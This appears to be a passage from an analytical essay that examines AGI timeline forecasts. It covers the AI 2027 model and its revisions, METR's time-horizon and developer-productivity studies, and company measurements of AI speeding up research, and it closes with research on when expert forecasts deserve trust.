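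METR also says that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. Going from 12 hours to 16 is less than half a doubling, so nobody can yet check most of the extrapolation to a month. The tasks also come mainly from software, where a program can often check the answer, so a month-long horizon on them would be weak evidence that AI could run a clinic for a month.

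Critics accuse the forecasters of extending straight lines on graphs. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that a straight line is a great place for a forecast to start. That is reasonable, but most of the disagreement is about what the forecasters added to the trend.

### From long tasks to a superhuman programmer

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) combined measurements with guesses to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder". The paper defined this as an AI that matches the company's best engineer on any coding task in AI research and works 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human research engineer with 5% of its computing power.

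| Input | What the forecasters could measure | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An 80% horizon of 15 minutes | Companies' unreleased models were about a month ahead |
| Doubling time | 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024 | 4.5 months |
| Shape of the trend | A few recent points above the old line | A 40–45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before |
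| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | Nothing | Lifland: 10 years. Jurkovic: 1.5 months |
| Making it fast and cheap enough | Rough costs and speeds on METR's tasks | 4 more months |

They disagreed most about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought six months would be enough if METR tested AI on real work against the best engineers. But METR's tasks are easier for AI than real work is, so he put the equivalent on its tests at ten years. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years, a span of almost 14 doublings. Those doublings would take more than five years at his assumed rate, so uncertainty about the required horizon alone could move the date by that much.

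The table below shows how much depends on the two largest guesses. It counts from March 2025 and leaves out the other adjustments.

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

All four dates come from the same measurements, but only one falls in 2027, and it is based on both the easier target and the accelerating trend.

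Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a method based on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. They estimated when AI would match the best human experts on it, then added the time needed to close seven gaps between those tidy problems and real work. The gaps included working on enormous codebases and working without ready-made tests to show whether the code is right. Lifland's median estimates for the seven gaps add up to about 43 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and Jurkovic's to 33. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who contributed to the same document, had a total of 75. Most of these numbers are informed guesses, and the document now carries a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

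FutureSearch explained its later dates in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. It argued that even on a single project, a team of AI agents has to choose an approach, divide the work and fit the pieces together. It added that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider everything that could go wrong. Lifland partly agreed, giving 2030 as his overall median after allowing for factors outside the models. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033.

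### Errors in the model

The most thorough early criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. One of titotal's main targets was the accelerating trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then even an infinite number of doublings takes only

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length by December 2028, however weak it was at the start. If AI in March 2025 could manage only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would reach Lifland's ten-year horizon just five months later. Measurements of AI's current ability therefore give the forecast little support, because the forecast barely depends on them.

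The forecasters accepted several of titotal's points. They withdrew one of their reasons for expecting acceleration and apologised for posting a graph on social media that did not match their model's typical results. But they still thought acceleration was plausible, because someone who can manage a one-month project has most of the skills needed for a two-month one. That seems right for people, but the forecasters had warned that it might not apply to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

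They found another mistake themselves and disclosed it in December 2025. The model assumed that AI would gradually speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, but the code calculated the speedup wrongly. In their example, research at the halfway point should have been going 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had made the model's median forecast about nine months too early.

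Both of these problems made AGI look closer than it should have. The forecasters may have checked their work less carefully when they liked the answer, but critics of a short timeline also search hardest for mistakes that shorten it. An older forecast, published by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020, was too slow because it underestimated progress in algorithms. According to Alexander's review, quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she predicted spending on computers and their price fairly well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by about 14, and 200% growth by about 59,000.

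In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objected that forecasters who list the gaps between a benchmark and real work have a bad record, because they keep finding new gaps after the old ones close. The respondent said people usually knew earlier benchmarks were far from AGI, but conceded that some experts once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well.

### Doubts about the evidence

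In the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) asks whether the public record can support any dated forecast. He examines 62 AI systems and finds that 52 of the 71 relevant measurements (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so they could all be wrong in the same way. Only seven systems have both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used to train them, which makes it hard to tell what is driving the trend. Costa chose the systems himself and does not claim the list is complete. He concludes that forecasting is still possible, but that a forecast date depends as much on how capabilities are measured as on the trend.

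Changes to METR's test have mattered for AI 2027. METR introduced a new version in January 2026, and Costa compared the seven systems measured on both versions. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling time of 5.5 months on the old version would therefore appear as about 4.6 months on the new one, even if AI had improved no faster.

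In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with work done inside AI companies. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. He argues that benchmarks select for tasks a machine can grade, while real work is messier. The record covers only four months at one company, but AI would have to do these research tasks for the scenario's later steps to happen.

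Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected more broadly in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published the same month as AI 2027. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This argument is persuasive for hospitals and courts but applies less clearly to an AI company, which can give its own programmers a new tool the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers also learn by putting AI into use, so slow adoption outside the company would slow research inside it.

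Members of the two groups agreed in a joint statement in November 2025 that AI would remain a normal technology until something like full AGI existed, and that full AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed about whether anyone was likely to do so.

### How the dates moved

The forecasters published new dates several times and also changed what they were forecasting. In December 2025 they replaced the superhuman coder with a somewhat easier milestone, the "automated coder". A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In November 2026 they focused on the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over the world's best human research team.

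| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (automated coder) | Early 2032 (automated coder) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (automated coder) | Mid-2030 (automated coder) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) |

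During 2025, Lifland's date moved about two years later, even though the new milestone was easier to reach. The delay would have been longer if the milestone had stayed the same.

Then, in April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR had tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and all three continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. METR's switch to its new test was one of their reasons, so by Costa's comparison part of this revision may reflect the change of test rather than progress in AI.

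Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He based this change on being impressed by Opus 4.6, not on a measurement. It removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each moves the date about six months earlier, roughly a third of his total revision.

Kokotajlo may have been right to lower the horizon he thought was needed to replace programmers. If a model with a modest horizon is surprisingly useful, the required horizon is probably lower than he thought. But Opus 4.6 then added a new point to the graph and gave him reasons for both a faster trend and a nearer target. If METR's test or Kokotajlo's impression overstated that model's ability, the error would affect his forecast more than once.

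By August the AI Futures Project was openly dissatisfied with time horizons, writing that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the programmers' unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

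The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They admitted they might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen some of the results before he set his. A reader also pointed out that 20 times the output of zero programmers is still zero, so speeding up human programmers by any factor shows nothing about whether AI can work without them.

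The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

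Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of that model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report. A result this unlikely may mean that the model is wrong or that the measurement is. Suppose METR would be eight times as likely to report a speed-up this large if it was real as if it was not. Someone who had trusted the model would then raise the probability that it was real from 4% to 25%, and would still think the true speed-up was probably smaller. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not surprise it.

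Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report, and that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own progress. METR's report was the forecasters' biggest source, though they said other evidence had also influenced them.

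### Grading the scenario

The forecasters have also compared AI 2027 with events. In April 2026 they judged that reality was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario. In August they put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included, and used 75% to calculate a new date. The scenario began in spring 2025 and, by their reckoning, reached an automated coder at the start of 2027, which is 1.75 years. At 75% of that speed it would take

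1.75 / 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years

which leads to the middle of 2027.

The 65% figure hides large differences between measures. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that it came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's effect on the speed of research was at only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A reply, apparently from one of the forecasters, pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than benchmark scores are, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up research.

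The scenario also predicted that China would combine its leading AI projects in mid-2026, which the forecasters concede seems not to have happened. They also concede that the leading American companies have weaker security than the scenario's OpenBrain had by then. The scenario was closer on China's best models, which it put about six months behind. The forecasters estimate the real gap at seven months.

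In August the group judged AI's effect on research to be well behind the scenario's schedule, and in November it said the effect was five months ahead. AI's contribution to research may have jumped in those three months, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody can measure it well.

### Did they update rationally?

We can test how well forecasters update without waiting for AGI. A forecaster who expects to be more confident next month already has a reason to be more confident now. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 40% chance and think that coming news has a one-third chance of raising this to 60% and a two-thirds chance of lowering it to 30%. The average is (60 + 30 + 30)/3 = 40, so this forecaster is consistent. Forecasters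 fail the test if other people could predict their revisions from information already available.

The test applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as an automated coder by the end of 2028, but not to the median date, because even a perfectly consistent forecaster's median moves later as uneventful years pass. A steady decline in the probability of a fixed event can also be consistent with good forecasting. If something has a 10% chance of happening by a deadline, a sensible forecaster's probability will fall to zero nine times out of ten.

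The forecasters mostly published medians, but these imply rough probabilities for fixed events. Their milestones changed, but can still be compared because anyone with AGI or a superhuman AI researcher must also have an automated coder.

| Event | April 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder by end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | About 50% or more | Below 50% | Above 50% | Higher still |
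| Automated coder by end of 2030 (Lifland) | About 50% or more | Below 50% | Above 50% | Higher still |

Both probabilities fell and then rose. In April, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noticed that the forecasters' dates had ended up between their original ones and their later ones. The forecasters had pushed their dates back two years in 2025 and then moved them earlier, so their record shows no obvious one-way drift. That pattern doesn't fit a forecaster who always postpones AGI or one who only wants to alarm people.

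But this test would be hard to fail with so few revisions. Counting the change before publication, Kokotajlo moved his date later twice and then earlier three times. If he had chosen each direction by coin flip, he would have reversed direction at most once 31% of the time. Even five moves in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Lifland's record adds little evidence, since the two work together and react to the same news.

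In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revision but says forecasters should have made much of it months earlier. He asks whether people needed METR staff to visit Anthropic before they believed what the companies had been saying about their own progress. If public statements already justified the change, the revision was predictable and the forecasters failed the test. But companies have an interest in making such claims, so it was reasonable to wait for someone else to check them. The best evidence for Mowshowitz's charge would be a prediction, made before November, of how much the forecasters would revise their forecast.

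The forecasters could make the test much stronger by publishing their probabilities for the same few events every quarter. Their current forecast will also face a simpler test soon. Suppose one forecaster sees a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, and a sceptic sees a 5% chance. If one arrives by then, the result will favour the forecaster by 12 to 1. If not, it will favour the sceptic by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. Since August, however, all the group's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments do so in 2027, neither side can claim a clear win.

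## Whether insiders judge AI's effect on their own work correctly

People who expect AGI soon often point to what they see at work. An engineer who finishes in a day what used to take a week may conclude that AI will soon do the whole job. That conclusion depends on the engineer correctly judging how much time AI saves, and in 2025 METR tested whether software developers can judge this correctly.

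### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

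Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, each taking about two hours. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of the time.

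| Whose estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On these figures, a task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the developers believed afterward that it had taken 48. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts their belief that AI had saved them time.

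Financial interest does not explain this mistake well. The machine-learning experts included people from leading AI companies, but the economists, who had much less to gain from hype, were just as wrong. METR had also offered to pay both groups for accurate predictions. The developers, who knew the work and had used the tools, came closer than either group of experts but still got the direction of the effect wrong.

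The developers were better at judging how long individual tasks would take than at judging AI's effect on their work. Their predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for tasks done without it. The measured result also relies on the times they reported for each task. They could say how long a task had taken, but not how long it would have taken under the other condition, because nobody can observe that.

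Screen recordings suggest why working with AI might have felt faster. Developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have thought they were faster because the work felt easier. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this contributed to the slowdown.

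The slowdown itself may not apply elsewhere. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI helped less because the developers knew their code very well and the projects were very large, and they warn against assuming the same result for new projects or unfamiliar code. The result also became outdated quickly. One participant wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that anyone still citing it three months later would be mistaken.

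### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In results published in February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero.

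METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made refusing easier by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

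Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on three-quarters of a developer's work and 50% on the rest, and the developer submits only the first kind to a trial. The trial will measure a 4% saving, but the true saving is about 15%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data using assumptions chosen to favour large gains, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

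METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. That is plausible, but the developers' refusal to work without AI is weak evidence of how large the speedup was, since the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

### Faster at what?

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but on three questions about the value of their work, the median estimates were only 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

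A researcher can honestly give two very different estimates of how much AI helps. Suppose the researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. But if the researcher would never have bothered to build the website without AI, it may be worth very little.

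METR has some reasons to think even the value estimates are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were overstating their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

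Company records don't rely on workers' memories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

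Some of that rise would have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same months, their main estimate of AI's effect fell to 1.46 times, a 46% gain. Two other statistical methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. AI helped much less in old code than in new, which fits METR's first trial.

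The developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting up their work, because the typical pull request became larger. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth.

### What the AI companies measure

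Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence must come from inside the companies. This seems right, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls "patchy, voluntary releases". The main measures from the autumn of 2026 come from quite different sources.

| Measure | Result | Who made the rating | Outside check |
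|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff polls | About 12 times as productive | Employees, about themselves | METR called them very weak evidence |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Claude leads 26% of the work | Anthropic, using its own models | Planned |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data | METR is an outsider, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
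| OpenAI's automated research intern | Achieved | OpenAI | Not part of METR's investigation |

Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other work records, and graded the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" if it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully on its own. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let independent evaluators monitor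 the figure.

Even an accurate estimate of Claude's share of the work would not measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses speed more directly, drawing on 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the estimated 1.9-fold acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would make AI's own contribution about 1.7 times. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, so the two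 accounts differ less than they seem to.

METR's figure has weaknesses too. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier years METR used for comparison.

In a March staff poll, 130 Anthropic researchers put their output at a median of about four times normal, according to gentic.news, and by October the average was about 12 times. Yet the company had made only about two years of progress in one year. Employees may still be right that some of their work goes 12 times as fast, because the slower work limits overall progress. If half the work sped up twelvefold and the other half not at all, the whole would go 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic.

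People whose views were closer to the scepticism of the first METR trial seem to have underestimated the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's official account was also too cautious, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It reports that METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and said the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. A company that only wanted to hype its progress would be unlikely to understate it, but one worried about regulation might.

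OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim at least describes what the system can do, but OpenAI both wrote the definition and decided that the system had met it.

### Stated tasks and felt speed

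An insider's report deserves the most weight when it names the task, the help a person gave and the result. For example, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step in research sessions with a human researcher's choice. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. A company can pick flattering examples, and someone has to decide which step was better, but an outsider with access could rerun the comparison.

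An employee's statement that AI has made them several times as productive deserves much less weight, because nobody can repeat the same month without AI to compare. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than people judging themselves.

This kind of error affects a forecast of AGI only if the forecast relies on people's own sense of how much AI speeds them up. One method the AI Futures Project added in August does, because it starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was making programmers twice as fast. If they were really only 25% faster, that gain would have to double twice to reach 100%. Each doubling takes five months, so the automated coder would arrive ten months later. Someone who started from Anthropic's staff polls would expect the automated coder in about four months.

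Forecasts that extend METR's time horizon have other problems, but they are based on tasks that AI completed, not on how fast people felt they were working. Experts also don't always overrate AI; in the 2022 tournament, they underestimated its benchmark scores. People can expect too little of AI on tests and too much of it at work, so no single correction applies to everything an insider says.

Becker and colleagues did not study whether the people who most overestimated AI's help also expected AGI soonest. A future trial could begin by asking participants when they expect AGI. If the two were correlated, critics would have evidence that enthusiasm affects both judgements, which they currently have to assume.

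## How much weight to give an expert's forecast

The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well but got no feedback that could correct their impression of how much AI was helping them. People who forecast AGI have a worse version of this problem, since they may wait decades to find out whether they were right.

### When experience produces good judgement

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters, astronomers, chess masters and livestock judges did well, while stockbrokers, parole officers, court judges and clinical psychologists did badly. Shanteau thought the difference came more from the tasks than from the people. Experts do well when they judge physical things instead of human behaviour, see similar problems repeatedly, learn how each one turned out, and can break a problem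 into parts.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters with excellent intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for points of disagreement and found few. Both accepted that intuition is reliable only if the environment is regular enough for certain signs to precede certain outcomes, and if the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel just as sure in environments too irregular to learn from.

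Kahneman and Klein added that someone can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. An engineer who sees at a glance that a training run is going wrong may have had feedback on that judgement hundreds of times, but has never found out whether a forecast of AGI was right.

| Feature of the task | Forecasting next year's benchmark scores | Forecasting the arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Many tests, with new models every few months | Happens once |
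| Feedback | Within months | None until AGI arrives |
| Agreement on what counts | Good, because the test fixes the scoring | Poor, because definitions differ |
| Regularity | Some trends have held for years | Unknown for the final stage |

A forecast that fails these conditions can still be right. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead because the theory behind it has passed thousands of tests. AGI forecasters also have some well-tested regularities, such as the relation between computing power and a model's errors in predicting text, but they have no tested theory of how much improvement would amount to AGI. Twenty years in the field is therefore a good reason to trust someone's forecast of next year's models, but a much weaker reason to trust their date for AGI.

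### Tetlock's test of political experts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Over nearly two decades, he collected more than 80,000 of their probability estimates. Typically, they estimated the probabilities of three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. He compared their forecasts with equal probabilities for every outcome and with simple statistical rules that projected recent trends.

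On average, the experts did little or no better than random guessing and clearly worse than the best forecasting rules. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read experts from other fields. In a later book, Tetlock wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Many AGI forecasts look at least that far ahead.

Some experts were consistently better than others. Using Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", who explained everything through one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who combined several ideas and doubted all of them. Hedgehogs, the kind of expert journalists like to quote, did especially badly on long-range questions in their own speciality, where they had the most knowledge to use in defence of their idea.

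When their predictions failed, experts often told Tetlock that they had been nearly right, or right about everything except the timing. A forecast of AGI by 2027 is a claim about timing, so a forecaster who says in 2028 that only the timing was off is admitting that the forecast was wrong.

Tetlock's findings apply best to what happens after AI systems reach the benchmarks, such as how companies, voters and governments will respond. Applying his average directly to AI would be a mistake, because benchmark scores often follow smooth curves, unlike elections and coups. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament also gave the actual benchmark results higher probabilities than the generalists did.

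### Choosing between experts who disagree

Most people who have to choose between experts can't judge the technical arguments themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can still use: the arguments the experts make and how they answer one another, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

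A novice can learn less from watching two experts debate than it seems. One may answer every objection while the other changes the subject, but the first may just be a quicker and more fluent debater. Counting supporters can also mislead. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. However many followers he has, their agreement adds no evidence for his opinion, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. It would add some if they could notice his mistakes and were willing to point them out.

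Goldman thought an expert's past record might be a novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can sometimes judge these records, because a claim they can't check at first may become easy to check later. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, for example, but anyone can see whether one happens on the predicted day.

No one can check AGI forecasts in this way until AGI arrives, and perhaps not even then if people disagree about what counts as AGI. Meanwhile, a novice can look at the forecaster's record on related questions that have already been settled. A good record on predicting benchmark results supports a different part of the forecast than a good record on predicting how quickly companies adopt new software, so it helps to know which part is in dispute.

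### What RAND found missing

Sarma and colleagues found that AGI forecasters lack most of the checks that climate modellers or economists rely on. A single person or team usually builds each influential model, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. AI 2027's forecasters, for example, had to find the December 2025 bug in their model themselves. Sarma and colleagues also note that AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters know how to forecast, but that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

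Another concern is that AI companies influence the tests used to measure their progress. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 model for conversation and entered it in a public ranking, but released a substantially different version. Neither episode shows that the underlying progress was false, but a forecaster who extrapolates from such scores relies on the companies' conduct as well as their technology.

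A forecast can also change what it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. Chip-makers then planned around it, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of AGI by 2030 may likewise attract money and talent that bring the date forward, or it may lead governments to slow the work down.

A forecaster's record is harder to interpret when the forecaster can influence the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues with unwashed hands and so gave them the disease. A company head who predicts fast progress, raises billions on that prediction and then achieves it has also partly caused the result. The forecast was still accurate, but it is weaker evidence that the company head can predict things they don't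 control, such as how soon hospitals will use the product.

Sarma and colleagues rate common signals by how consistent and independent they are. They give high marks to trends in computing power, to capital investment and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, and low marks to any specific year. This seems broadly right, though the mark for investment is generous. As they point out, the companies that invest most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, so the spending and the forecasts may reflect the same opinion.

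The review itself shows how an error survives without independent checks. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim that expert predictions of AI were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, which Grace had traced ten years earlier to a misread spreadsheet column. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also wrote most of the first draft. The researchers checked the citations and saw no sign that the models' errors leaned in one direction. But these companies have a large stake in the subject, so their models are an odd choice for a review that recommends institutional independence.

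### A procedure in five steps

These findings suggest an order in which to examine any forecast of AGI.

1. Fix the definition and the date. Find out what the system must be able to do, whether it has to exist in a laboratory or be in wide use, and whether the year is the earliest possible one, the most likely one or the one with a 50% chance.
2. Ask what evidence the forecaster cites, and whether anyone outside the forecaster's organisation can check it.
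3. Look at forecasts the person has made that events have already settled, including the ones nobody quotes any more.
4. Discount for the forecaster's stake, and count people who rely on the same sources as fewer witnesses than they appear to be.
5. Ask what result, by what date, would change the forecaster's mind.

The definition comes first because readers can't judge anything else without it. The evidence comes before the forecaster's stake because readers who can check an argument don't need to trust the person making it. Only the part of a forecast that outsiders must take on trust needs discounting, and the likelihood-ratio example at the start gives an idea of how much.

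Shared sources are easy to overlook in the fourth step. Costa examined measurements from 16 sources, but METR's share was so large that the 16 were equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. Two forecasters who cite different charts may therefore depend on the same tasks and methods.

### Amodei: powerful AI "as early as 2026"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it could also take much longer. He defined it as a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks at tasks a person could do on a computer. This definition is clearer than most and concerns what a system can do rather than how widely people use it. But "as early as 2026" is only the start of a range. Someone who gave 2026 a 5% chance could honestly have written the same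 sentence, and the sentence will not be false if 2026 ends without powerful AI.

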